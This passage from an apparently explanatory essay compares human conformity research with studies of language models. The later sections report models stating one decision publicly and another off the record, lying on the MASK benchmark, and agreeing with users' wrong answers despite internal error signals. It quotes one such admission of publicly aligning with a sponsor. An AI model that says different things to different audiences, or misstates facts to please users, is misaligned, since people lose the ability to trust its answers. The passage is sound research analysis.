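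The persistent errors are harder to explain as reasoning, since the participants now knew that the evidence was worthless. The group's answer may have altered the memory itself. If so, the woman would remember a blue coat and no longer know where the colour came from. Telling her that the group was unreliable wouldn't help much, because she doesn't think she is relying on the group.

Ordinary forgetting must also explain some of the persistent errors, since the retest came about two weeks after the film. *Social Conformity in Autism* offers a rough check, because on some questions the wrong answers supposedly came from a computer algorithm. At the retest, participants without autism still gave the wrong answer on 19.2 per cent of those questions, against 27.0 per cent when the source was other people, a statistically reliable difference. Among autistic participants the figures were 22.5 and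 28.1 per cent, and the difference was not reliable. Much of the lasting error evidently does not require a human source. People forget, treat a computer's answer as evidence, or pick up a wrong detail just by reading it.

The retest is a good measure of whether a change lasts after the reason for it is gone, but asking a language model again in a fresh conversation cannot show this.

### What brain activity adds

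Edelson and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen. They compared brain activity before errors that later persisted with activity before errors that later reverted. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion and learning, was more active before errors that persisted, and its activity was more strongly linked to that of the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories. They concluded that social influence had changed how the brain stored the memory.

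*Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence*, a follow-up paper by Edelson, Dudai and colleagues, proposed that this early activity also makes later correction less likely. When the amygdala affected the hippocampus more strongly during the misleading influence, the researchers later saw less activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that they connect with correcting the error.

An earlier, equally well-known experiment suggested a very different role for the amygdala. In *Neurobiological Correlates of Social Conformity and Independence During Mental Rotation*, Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2005) asked people in a scanner whether two three-dimensional shapes were the same shape seen from different angles. People got about 14 per cent of problems wrong when working alone, 32 per cent when shown wrong answers from computers, and 41 per cent when shown wrong answers from four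 other people, who were actors.

When participants went along with the actors' wrong answers, Berns and colleagues saw changes mainly in brain regions that handle vision and spatial reasoning. They took this as a sign that the group had altered what participants perceived, not just what they chose to say. When participants disagreed with the group, the amygdala was more active, which Berns and colleagues interpreted as the emotional strain of disagreeing alone.

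The amygdala was more active during independence in one experiment and during lasting agreement in the other. These findings don't conflict, because the experiments used different tasks and comparisons. But a researcher who saw only an active amygdala could not tell whether the person was showing independence or lasting agreement.

This is the general weakness of inferring a mental state from brain activity. An experiment can show that a region tends to be active when people are in some state. To infer the state from the activity, we also need to know how often the region is active when people are not in that state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 80 per cent of cases of lasting change and in 60 per cent of other cases, and that 40 per cent of all cases are lasting. Among 100 cases, the region will be active in 32 of the 40 lasting ones and 36 of the 60 others,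 so seeing the activity raises the probability of lasting change only from 40 to 47 per cent.

Most brain regions that researchers have linked to conformity are also active in many other situations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Following the Crowd* describes a study in which Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell scanned people after they had learned others' opinions and found changes in two regions that respond to things people value. The article presents this as evidence that people had genuinely adopted the opinions. They may have, but the article also notes that the same regions respond to food, water and money. If agreeing with others is itself rewarding, these regions could be active in someone who is only trying to fit in.

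There is also little evidence that normative and informational influence look different in the brain. According to *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, both seem to involve the same dopamine circuits, which register the gap between what a person expected and what happened. *Playing nice* tested whether activity in the anterior cingulate cortex marks normative conformity and activity in the hippocampus marks informational conformity. Among 28 participants, the hippocampus was more active when the group was mostly right than when it was mostly wrong. The cingulate as a whole showed no difference, and a small area around the location that Edelson and colleagues reported showed only a marginal one.

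Researchers can also fit an explanation to almost any pattern. In *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits*, women who scored high on psychopathic traits tended to show more amygdala activity when they went on to defy the group. The paper suggests that conflicts with the group were especially salient to these women, but describes this as counterintuitive, because an unpleasant conflict should teach people to conform.

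This criticism applies less to Edelson and colleagues than to Berns and colleagues. Edelson and colleagues used participants' answers a week later to identify the lasting errors, then used the scans to find what had been different beforehand. Brain activity can be useful for prediction in this way even if nobody knows what mental state it reflects. *The neuroscience of social conformity* cites another case, in which a signal of disagreement in the medial frontal cortex predicted changes in preference several months later. Berns and colleagues did no such retest, so their claim that perception had changed depends entirely on what the active regions usually do.

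### How a public statement can change a private opinion

In the experiments described so far, people heard an opinion and either adopted it or didn't. Expressing an opinion for purely external reasons may also lead a person to believe it afterwards, in which case compliance would help cause acceptance.

Kelman had studied this in his doctoral research. Seventh-grade pupils heard a speaker disagree with their opinions about comic books, then wrote essays giving their views. He strongly encouraged some pupils to support the speaker and promised them an attractive reward for doing so. He gave others much more freedom. The pupils who were promised the reward conformed more in their essays, but those given more freedom changed their minds more.

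Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, thought this result was suggestive but not conclusive, because more pupils had conformed when the reward was larger, so those who conformed in each group were different kinds of pupils. The two researchers designed an experiment in which nearly everyone would make the same false statement and only the payment would vary.

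Their prediction came from Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs don't fit together and try to reduce the discomfort. A student who thinks a task was dull and knows that he has called it fun has two conflicting beliefs. A good reason for having called it fun reduces the conflict. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote the total dissonance as a function of D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with the statement and C is the sum of everything that justifies it.

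If D is 4, a dollar counts as a justification of 1, and twenty dollars counts as 12, then the ratio is 0.8 (4/5) for the student who got a dollar and 0.25 (4/16) for the student who got twenty. Neither can take back what he said, but either can reduce the conflict by deciding that the task wasn't so dull after all, and the student who got a dollar has more reason to. So the theory predicts that a smaller reward will change opinions more, as long as it is large enough to get people to make the statement.

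The experimenters recruited 71 male students at Stanford University. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that an assistant usually told the next participant how enjoyable the experiment was, but could not come that day. He asked to hire the student instead, offering some students one dollar and others twenty. He did not ask a control group to do this.

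The next participant was actually a young woman working for the experimenters. When she mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, most students assured her that it was very interesting. An interviewer who did not know how much each student had received then asked him to rate the tasks. The students believed the interview was part of a separate survey by the psychology department, so they had less reason to keep up the pretence.

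| Condition (20 students each) | How enjoyable the tasks were (−5 to +5) | Desire to take part in a similar experiment (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no false statement | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| One dollar | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Twenty dollars | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students paid twenty dollars rated the tasks about the same as the control group did, so on average they had only complied. Those paid one dollar had told the same story and apparently come to believe it, at least in part. The differences between their enjoyment ratings and those of both other groups were statistically significant. Their desire to take part again differed by about as much, but the answers varied more, so these differences could be due to chance.

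The students who received a dollar may instead have argued harder and so talked themselves into believing what they said. Janis and King had earlier found that people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read one aloud or only listened. Festinger and Carlsmith checked this explanation by secretly recording the conversations and having two people rate them without knowing how much each student was paid. The students who received twenty dollars were, if anything, slightly more enthusiastic and persuasive.

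Attitudes could also change without discomfort. The psychologist Daryl Bem later argued that people often work out their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would. A student who remembers praising the tasks for only a dollar may conclude that he must have liked them.

The experiment itself also has weaknesses. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 students, seven from the one-dollar condition and four from the twenty-dollar condition. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they were being paid to say otherwise, and a third had asked for her phone number so that he could explain. If the students who disliked the tasks most were also the most likely to tell her the truth, excluding them raised the average. If all seven had given the same rating as the control group, the one-dollar average would have been about +0.9 instead of +1.35. The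 effect would have been smaller but still present, but with only 20 students in each condition, the original result was already not very secure.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay in favour of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They reminded some students that they were free to refuse, and told others to write. A student who feels free to refuse has less excuse for what he wrote, so he should feel more dissonance and change his opinion more. Psychologists call both this design and the earlier one that used payment induced compliance.

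*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the essay version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. The test was modelled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each condition and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times the average in this literature. Some participants wrote against their own opinion after being reminded that they had a choice, some did so with little choice, and the rest wrote a neutral essay.

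Choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes. This is a serious problem for the theory, because choice was supposed to determine how much dissonance the essay caused. Vaidis and colleagues conclude that the design may not provide robust evidence for dissonance. But people who had written against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from those who had written a neutral essay. So arguing for a position may well make people more favourable to it, even if the reason isn't the one Festinger gave.

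This result makes Janis and King's explanation seem more plausible. Someone who has to write in favour of higher fees must think of arguments for them, and may find some convincing whether or not she chose to write. Kelman's results are further evidence against explaining the change by dissonance alone. Pupils with more freedom changed their opinions more even when their essays did not support the speaker, and these pupils had no insincere statement to justify.

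The replication doesn't directly test the 1959 results, because nobody in it was paid one dollar or twenty to lie to another person. Misleading someone face to face may affect people in a way that writing an essay doesn't. Still, the best-known evidence that small rewards change minds is a single experiment with 60 students, and the largest test of a closely related prediction did not support it.

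### Compliance and acceptance as stages

If agreeing aloud can change what people think, a person may comply at first and accept later. A committee member might dislike a proposal but vote for it because the chair is watching. Over the next month she has to defend her vote to her colleagues, so she thinks of reasons for it, and some come to seem right to her. A secret ballot on the day of the vote would have revealed her objection, but one held a month later might not.

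People can also stop believing something they had accepted. Kelman's students agreed with the student leader in private but stopped agreeing once they were no longer thinking about him, and some participants who followed the group's account of the film probably believed it until they learned that it was random. An experimenter who asks only once can therefore establish, at most, whether someone is complying or has accepted an opinion at that moment.

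## Ten models answering in public and off the record

A person who answers in public and then in private remembers the first answer, which can influence the second. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by giving it the same conversation twice, changing only what it is told about who will read the reply, and comparing the results. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* does this with ten models, in debates where one participant may have something to gain by agreeing with the other.

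### The debates

In each debate, two copies of one model play people who must make a yes-or-no decision. They decide whether to promote an employee, endorse a climate bill as a coalition, or submit a scientific manuscript before the last experiments are finished. The prompts give the agents roles that naturally lead to disagreement, but don't instruct either agent to persuade the other or reach a consensus. One agent has the more influential role, such as the chair of the coalition, and the researchers put pressure on the other.

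Extra background in the prompt creates the pressure. In two of the five conditions, a past event, such as a favour, or an expected one, such as a future evaluation, makes it useful for the pressured agent to agree with its partner. In two others, the background gives the agent a reason to stand by the view that suits its role. The fifth condition adds no background.

Each debate lasts five rounds. At each turn, the agent gives a decision with a short justification and answers a 15-question survey. It does this once off the record, after being told that the other participant will not see the response, and once in public. Only the public decision and justification go into the transcript that both agents read. The researchers ran 750 debates, five for each combination of ten models, three scenarios and five conditions.

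The pressured agent's public and confidential decisions differed on 2.8 per cent of turns without extra background, on 39.9 per cent when the background made agreeing useful, and on 0.5 per cent when it supported the agent's own role. Extra background alone therefore does not make the decisions differ, and neither does the promise of confidentiality, which was the same in every condition.

When the pressure came from a past event, the public and off-the-record decisions differed on 9 per cent of turns for Claude Opus 4.6, 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 92 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it came from an expected event, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was still 91 per cent, but the rate for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was zero, compared with 31 per cent for a past event.

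A difference of zero can mean that the agent resisted in both channels or conformed in both. The researchers also report how often each channel matched the partner's public decision. Combining these figures with the differences gives the share of turns in each of Allen's four cells. The table covers the two conditions in which agreeing was useful, with 150 turns for each model.

| Model | Agreed in neither channel (%) | Agreed only in public (%) | Agreed in both (%) | Agreed only off the record (%) |
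|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 91 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 19 | 72 | 3 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 16 | 67 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 60 | 17 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 64 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 67 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75 | 7 | 4 | 13 |

Agreeing only in public, which looks like compliance, was common in just four models, and they accounted for about four fifths of such turns. The other six models held out on most turns, and when they did agree in public, they also agreed off the record in 59 per cent of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed only off the record more often than it agreed only in public, which looks more like concealed acceptance. The headline figure of 40 per cent therefore includes many turns on which models agreed in both channels, as well as apparent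 compliance.

### What the confidential replies show

Some confidential replies mention the pressure. In one debate, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first opposed a promotion both publicly and off the record. From the second round on, it supported the promotion publicly but continued to oppose it off the record. In the last round, it wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

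This reads like an admission of compliance, but the researchers state that they do not treat confidential replies as evidence of what a model believes, and they have good reasons for this caution.

The model explained its public support only after giving it. By the last round, the transcript contained three rounds of public support for the promotion, and the background gave the agent a reason to be grateful to a sponsor. Anyone who read both could guess why a person in that position had gone along. The model also had no record of its earlier confidential replies, so it could not have been recalling its private views. It may have produced a plausible explanation for a public statement that had some other cause.

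The model may also be acting the part of someone speaking in confidence. The influential agents were under no added pressure, yet some of them made confidential admissions too. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the chair of the coalition, wrote that its own compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly", but still supported endorsement. The low figures in the other conditions don't rule out acting, because a competent novelist would also make a character say one thing in public and another in private only when the character had something to lose.

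Another difficulty is that the agent's original opinion came from the prompt. With no added background, the pressured agents rarely agreed with their partners in public, because their roles gave them reasons not to. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed on 12 per cent of turns, and every other model on under 3 per cent. An agent that privately opposes the promotion may therefore just be restating its role. This differs from the case of a model that learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia but tells a user that it is Sydney.

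Even if the confidential replies reflect a private judgment, that judgment is not always settled. Over five rounds of a debate about the manuscript, GPT-OSS-120B's confidential decision changed three times, from delaying submission to submitting, back to delaying, and finally to submitting again. Its public decision changed in step until the last round.

The survey answers diverged much less than the decisions. Under pressure, only 6.6 per cent of pairs of answers fell on opposite sides of neutral, up from 2.6 per cent without it. Answers about the merits of the proposal, such as whether the evidence was sufficient, differed on average by about 1 per cent of the length of the scale. So the agents often gave similar assessments in both channels but reached opposite decisions. That need not be insincere, since a committee member can openly vote for a bill she considers flawed to keep a coalition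 together. But the justifications also diverged. With the decisions removed from the texts, a classifier's average estimated probability that the two justifications contradicted each other rose from 2 to 19 per cent.

The fixed order of the questions is a smaller concern. The model always gave its confidential response before its public one, but it generated each separately from the same transcript, without seeing its other responses from that turn, so the first could not influence the second. A person asked in that order might try to stay consistent.

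The debates show that several leading models reliably write different things for different audiences when a prompt describes someone with a reason to do so. They don't test whether a model that gives in on a question of fact has kept the right answer, because that requires questions that have right answers.

### Lies measured against unpressured answers

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses questions of this kind. Each of its 1,500 test items concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. A prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example because it is writing a press statement or a grant proposal.

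The researchers also asked the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they added two indirect questions about related details. If all the answers were consistent, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They counted a pressured statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true. A model that wrongly thinks the poverty rate was 4 per cent, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Evasive replies did not count as lies, nor did replies on topics where the model had no consistent belief.

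Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27 per cent of the items, GPT-4o on 45 per cent and Grok 2 on 63 per cent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. The more lasting result is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so ignorance was evidently not the cause of much of the false output.

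It is reasonable to assume that a model under pressure still believes its unpressured answer, because Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might change what the model believed, namely those that claimed new evidence or cited a well-researched thesis. The pressure in the remaining prompts is almost purely normative. For example, a request for a favourable press statement gives the model a reason to misstate the poverty rate, but no reason to change its belief about it.

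By contrast, a user's disagreement, such as "I believe it is Sydney," gives a model both a social reason to agree and some evidence, though the evidence is usually weak. The prompts that Ren and colleagues had to exclude closely resemble the ones that cause capitulation. Their method would therefore count a model as lying even if the user had persuaded it.

### Why asking again in a fresh conversation proves little

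Suppose a user insists to two models that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and one merely complies while the other is persuaded. A researcher then opens a new conversation with each and asks for the capital. Both answer "Canberra", the first because it never stopped believing it and the second because the new conversation doesn't contain what persuaded it.

The test fails because starting a new conversation removes the persuasion as well as the audience. The human experiments removed only the audience. Kelman's students were no longer under the speaker's surveillance when they filled in the last questionnaire, but they had still heard his speech. Edelson and colleagues' participants came to the retest with a possibly altered memory of the film. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so unless the product saves notes between conversations, asking the model again only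 shows how it would have answered before the persuasion.

A correct answer in a new conversation rules out simple ignorance and shows what the model says without the pressure. It doesn't show what the model believed while it was under pressure.

A better test leaves the user's claim in the conversation and changes something else.

| Test | Is the user's claim still in the text? | Complying model answers | Persuaded model answers |
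|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | No | Canberra | Canberra |
| Same conversation, off the record | Yes | Canberra | Sydney |
| Same conversation, after the user admits to guessing | Yes, but discredited | Canberra | Canberra or Sydney |

Only the off-the-record question clearly separates the two models, and only if the model takes "off the record" to mean it has no audience. The admission has the same weakness as Edelson and colleagues' retest, since a persuaded model may reasonably change its answer back.

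Ren and colleagues tried a version of the same-conversation test with GPT-4o. After the model replied under pressure, they asked it to step out of its role and report whether the reply had been true. Its answers matched their classification of the replies as honest or dishonest in 83.6 per cent of cases. They take this as support for their method, and it shows that the model could usually recognise its false statements. But the model was judging a finished reply under a new instruction, and it could have evaluated the statement for the first time then. Only its activations during the original reply could show whether it was representing the statement as false while writing it.

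### Named ballots and invented majorities

Two other experiments keep other people's opinions in the prompt while a model answers, and measure how far it moves towards them. Participants in the experiments by Asch and by Deutsch and Gerard also answered knowing other people's opinions.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used the setup closest to the partitions. Six models voted on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt told each model that it was one of 20 people at a meeting, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that the people it had consulted preferred the other. One sentence made the ballot either secret or named, with named votes visible to the whole group.

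When four people had been consulted, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B followed them more often if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but switched much more often when the vote would also count in its performance review. Bito and colleagues also varied the evidence by stating that the people consulted had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting. This increased agreement in five of the six models. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, did not respond to any of these changes.

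If we apply Sowden and colleagues' subtraction to the models, the extra agreement under a named ballot is compliance. The agreement that remains under a secret ballot is harder to classify, since a voter who likes apples may choose a banana because her colleagues want one, and still prefer apples. As in the debates, the private preference is only a line in the prompt, so the model has no judgment of its own to keep or abandon.

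Another of their results is hard to explain as a response to evidence. The prompt described past meetings in which the group had adopted the proposals of a speaker in a green shirt. Three of the six models then followed a different speaker more often if that speaker also wore green. One model followed the speaker in green less often, and two never followed the speaker.

These results are less firm than 120 runs per condition would normally make them. Bito and colleagues set three of the models to give their most likely answer every time and the two Llama models to do nearly the same, so most of the repetitions add little information. Different wording or a different choice might give different results.

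Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) studied the variation between answers in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, to show which words it preferred and how strongly. It then chose between pairs of words, alongside two filler options, 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. The other participants were invented, and every trial was a new conversation.

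One sentence described hikers motivated by stories of a ______ view. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular". After five participants had chosen "spectacular", it chose that word every time. But it never chose "obstructed", even after ten participants had.

The averages follow the same pattern. With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by 49 percentage points when the group gave a word that the model often wrote itself. It rose by 30 points for a close synonym that the model had never written and by 24 points for a word with a partly similar meaning, but did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. For the model's own words, a single participant produced a rise of 22 points, and increasing the number from five to ten made little difference. With ten participants, the rise for these words ranged from 33 points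 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Asch's subjects followed the group to a plainly wrong line on more than a third of the critical trials, whereas these models essentially never followed it to a plainly unsuitable word. They gave way mostly where several answers were acceptable, and changing from "breathtaking" to "spectacular" concedes very little. Language models are also unusually good at this task, so the result may not carry over to facts that they know less well.

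Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call shifts towards a model's own words informational and shifts towards other words normative, though they use the terms only as labels. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the other participants would see the answer, so in an experiment on people the whole shift would count as acceptance.

The size of the shift can't confirm this, because evidence and a habit of agreeing could produce the same numbers. A language model gives every possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so raising one answer's score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose a unanimous group multiplies the odds of its answer by 20. An answer that the model would otherwise choose 30 per cent of the time rises to about 90 per cent, while one that it would choose 0.1 per cent of the time rises only to about 2 per cent. The model therefore appears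 to respond to other people's opinions as a careful reasoner would, changing its answer only when it was already undecided, even if the factor of 20 comes from training that rewarded agreement.

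## Models that carry an error signal while agreeing

When a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations may still mark the claim as false, much as a person can comply while privately disagreeing. A 2026 preprint argues that this happens in many models. Its methods come from earlier research on the simpler question of whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones.

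### The search for truth in activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without relying on its output or on human labels. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, each once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then fitted a linear probe that assigned each version a probability of being true, requiring the two probabilities to add up to about 1 and one of them to be close to 0.

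If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² for inconsistency plus 0.2² for lack of confidence, or 0.05 in total. Giving both versions 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but the penalty for lack of confidence is 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties other than truth would meet both requirements.

The probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. In a smaller test, more relevant to compliance, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The misleading text had made UnifiedQA's answers worse without damaging the information in its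 activations.

Later work cast doubt on whether this kind of probe finds knowledge. Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations for "Yes" and "No" separately, so that the probe wouldn't just detect which word came last. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the probe then picks up the next most prominent difference, which need not be knowledge. If every prompt also included someone's opinion, agreement with that opinion would meet the probe's requirements as well as truth does, because exactly one answer in each pair would agree with it.

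In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used labels instead. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they fed a model true and false statements one at a time and trained a small neural network on the activations. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". The probes may have learned, for example, that Paris and France belong together, which doesn't help them judge "Paris is not in France".

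In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to this criticism by building sets of very simple statements that included negations. Negations also help distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, even though this makes the statement false. A probe that only measured how probable a sentence was would therefore get many negations wrong.

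They also showed that some of these activations affect what a model says. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and copied in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Copying the activations at the end of the sentence shifted the model towards "TRUE". Larger models also represented truth more generally. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false sentences about which number is larger separated in the opposite direction from sentences about which is smaller, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated in the same direction.

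These prompts contained no disagreement, so researchers studying capitulation had to look for a similar signal in prompts where a user states a wrong answer.

### The same heads for false statements and wrong opinions

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a preprint by Pandey, studies twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It contrasts two explanations of sycophancy. In the first, "blind agreement", the model has learned to please and does not distinguish right from wrong opinions. In the second, which Pandey favours, the model registers the error, but later processing still produces agreement.

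Pandey used trivia questions in two kinds of prompt. One presents a right or wrong answer as the user's opinion and asks "Am I correct?" The other asks whether a statement is true or false, without giving a user's opinion. The two kinds used different questions, so shared facts could not explain a match between them.

To find a direction for each kind, Pandey recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the model replies. The preprint's "sycophancy direction" is the average over prompts with wrong opinions minus the average over prompts with right opinions. A second direction is the average over false statements minus the average over true ones. If activations had only two numbers, the first subtraction might give (4, 0) and the second (3, 1). The cosine measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.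 In this example it would be 0.95.

Pandey scored attention heads in a similar way. Each head's score is the size of the difference between what it adds to the residual stream, on average, after wrong opinions and after right ones. Pandey ranked the heads by this score, then ranked them again using true and false statements. The overlap is the share of top heads that appear in both rankings.

Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 appeared in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the share of top heads that appeared in both rankings ranged from 40 per cent (Phi-4) to 87 per cent (Gemma-2-2B), with a median of 67 per cent. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that did not require judging correctness, only 5 of Gemma-2-2B's 15 top heads still matched. In seven models that Pandey told outright to lie, 25 to 74 per cent of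 the top heads matched those for wrong opinions.

This is good evidence against purely blind agreement, since we wouldn't expect a model that ignored whether the user was right to process wrong opinions differently. But the size of the overlap is less surprising than it looks, because "Am I correct?" and "Is this true or false?" are nearly the same question. A model that treated the user's opinion as another statement to check would produce the same result.

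### What happens when the heads are removed

Pandey then set the shared heads to zero, or removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, and counted how often the models agreed with wrong opinions.

| Model | What Pandey removed | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared heads | 28 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shared heads | 100 | 39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Sycophancy direction | 10.5 | 100 |
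| Llama-3.1-70B | Sycophancy direction | 39 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sycophancy direction | 3.5 | 30.5 |

In the preprint's central result, removing the heads from Gemma-2-2B nearly tripled agreement but left accuracy on true-or-false questions at about 70 per cent, so the heads affect how the model treats a user's opinion much more than they affect its judgment of facts. But the increase suggests that the heads help the model resist the user, because removing them should have reduced agreement if they caused it.

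The preprint is inconsistent on this point. Pandey writes in discussing the overlap that the heads are needed to resist user pressure, but in the conclusion describes the heads that detect a false statement as "the same heads that drive agreement with it".

Two results do suggest that the heads can drive agreement. Removing them from Qwen3-8B reduced agreement by 61 points. Pandey also disabled every attention head in Gemma-2-2B and then restored the top shared heads one by one. Restoring two raised agreement to 58 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the intact model in that test. But attention heads carry information from the question to the position where the reply begins. With only two of the 208 heads working, very little of that information can reach the reply, so the model's agreement is weak evidence of deference to users.

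A simpler explanation is that the heads carry information about whether an answer is right, and that a model without this information gives a default reply, which might be "yes" in one model and "no" in another. This would account for the opposite effects in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, though nobody has tested it. It would also help to know how often the altered Gemma-2-2B agrees with correct opinions. If it agrees with nearly all of them too, it has stopped distinguishing right opinions from wrong ones.

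Much of the original agreement may also have come from questions that Gemma-2-2B couldn't answer correctly on its own. It got 31 per cent of the true-or-false questions wrong with no user in the prompt, and it agreed with 28 per cent of wrong opinions.

In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no reliable effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, where other heads can do the same work. Removing the direction did affect both models, so the information seems to matter even where no small set of heads is essential.

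### Opinions without a right answer

Pandey also tested claims that are matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the top heads for these prompts were also among the top heads for wrong answers and false statements. But the direction they wrote to the residual stream for opinions was almost unrelated to the direction for factual errors, with a cosine below 0.14 either way. By comparison, the top heads' outputs for wrong answers and for false statements had an average cosine between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model.

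The same head can do both because it moves whatever information is present. It passes on the error when the user names the wrong capital, but if the user likes pineapple on pizza, there is no error and it passes on something else that matters for the reply. Removing the shared heads changed agreement with such opinions only slightly, and the direction of the change differed between models.

This makes it less likely that the signal for wrong answers just reflects agreement or disagreement in general. It also weakens the argument based on overlapping heads, because two tasks can evidently share heads without sharing information. Pandey's case for an error signal therefore depends more on the similarity of the directions than on the head counts, and the similarity is only moderate in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.44, while randomly relabelled data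 reached 0.38 in one case out of twenty.

### Whether the signal is there when the model gives in

The preprint's title makes a claim about models that agree with a wrong opinion, but the sycophancy direction comes from all the prompts with wrong opinions, whether or not the model agreed. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72 per cent of these opinions and Llama-3.3-70B 96.5 per cent. The error signal might be strong when a model rejects the opinion and weak or absent when it agrees, and the average would still show a clear difference between wrong and right opinions.

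The direction may even reflect the reply itself. Pandey converted it into words for Gemma-2-2B and found that one end favours "neither", "none" and "nothing", while the other favours "yup", "agreed" and "yes". At the last position of the prompt, the model is about to answer. If it usually says no to wrong opinions and yes to right ones, subtracting one average from the other will partly capture the coming "no", and removing that would increase agreement.

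Pandey used the logit lens to compare trials in which models gave in with trials in which they resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups was largest in a middle or late layer and then shrank. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer. But the gap doesn't show which answer the model favoured in either group. The middle layers might have favoured the right answer in both, or might already have favoured the user's answer in the trials where the model gave in. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no sign of a late override.

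The best evidence for Pandey's explanation comes from Qwen3-8B, which the preprint mostly treats as a difficult case. The model agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, so its signal can't come from trials in which it resisted. Its activations still separated wrong opinions from right ones, and a probe trained on that difference could usually tell false statements from true ones. This model, at least, seems to carry information that the user is wrong while agreeing with him.

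Even this case is not clearly compliance. When Qwen3-8B was asked whether statements were true or false, with no user to agree with, it was right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. It apparently failed to use the error signal in either situation, so pressure from the user probably does not explain why it agreed.

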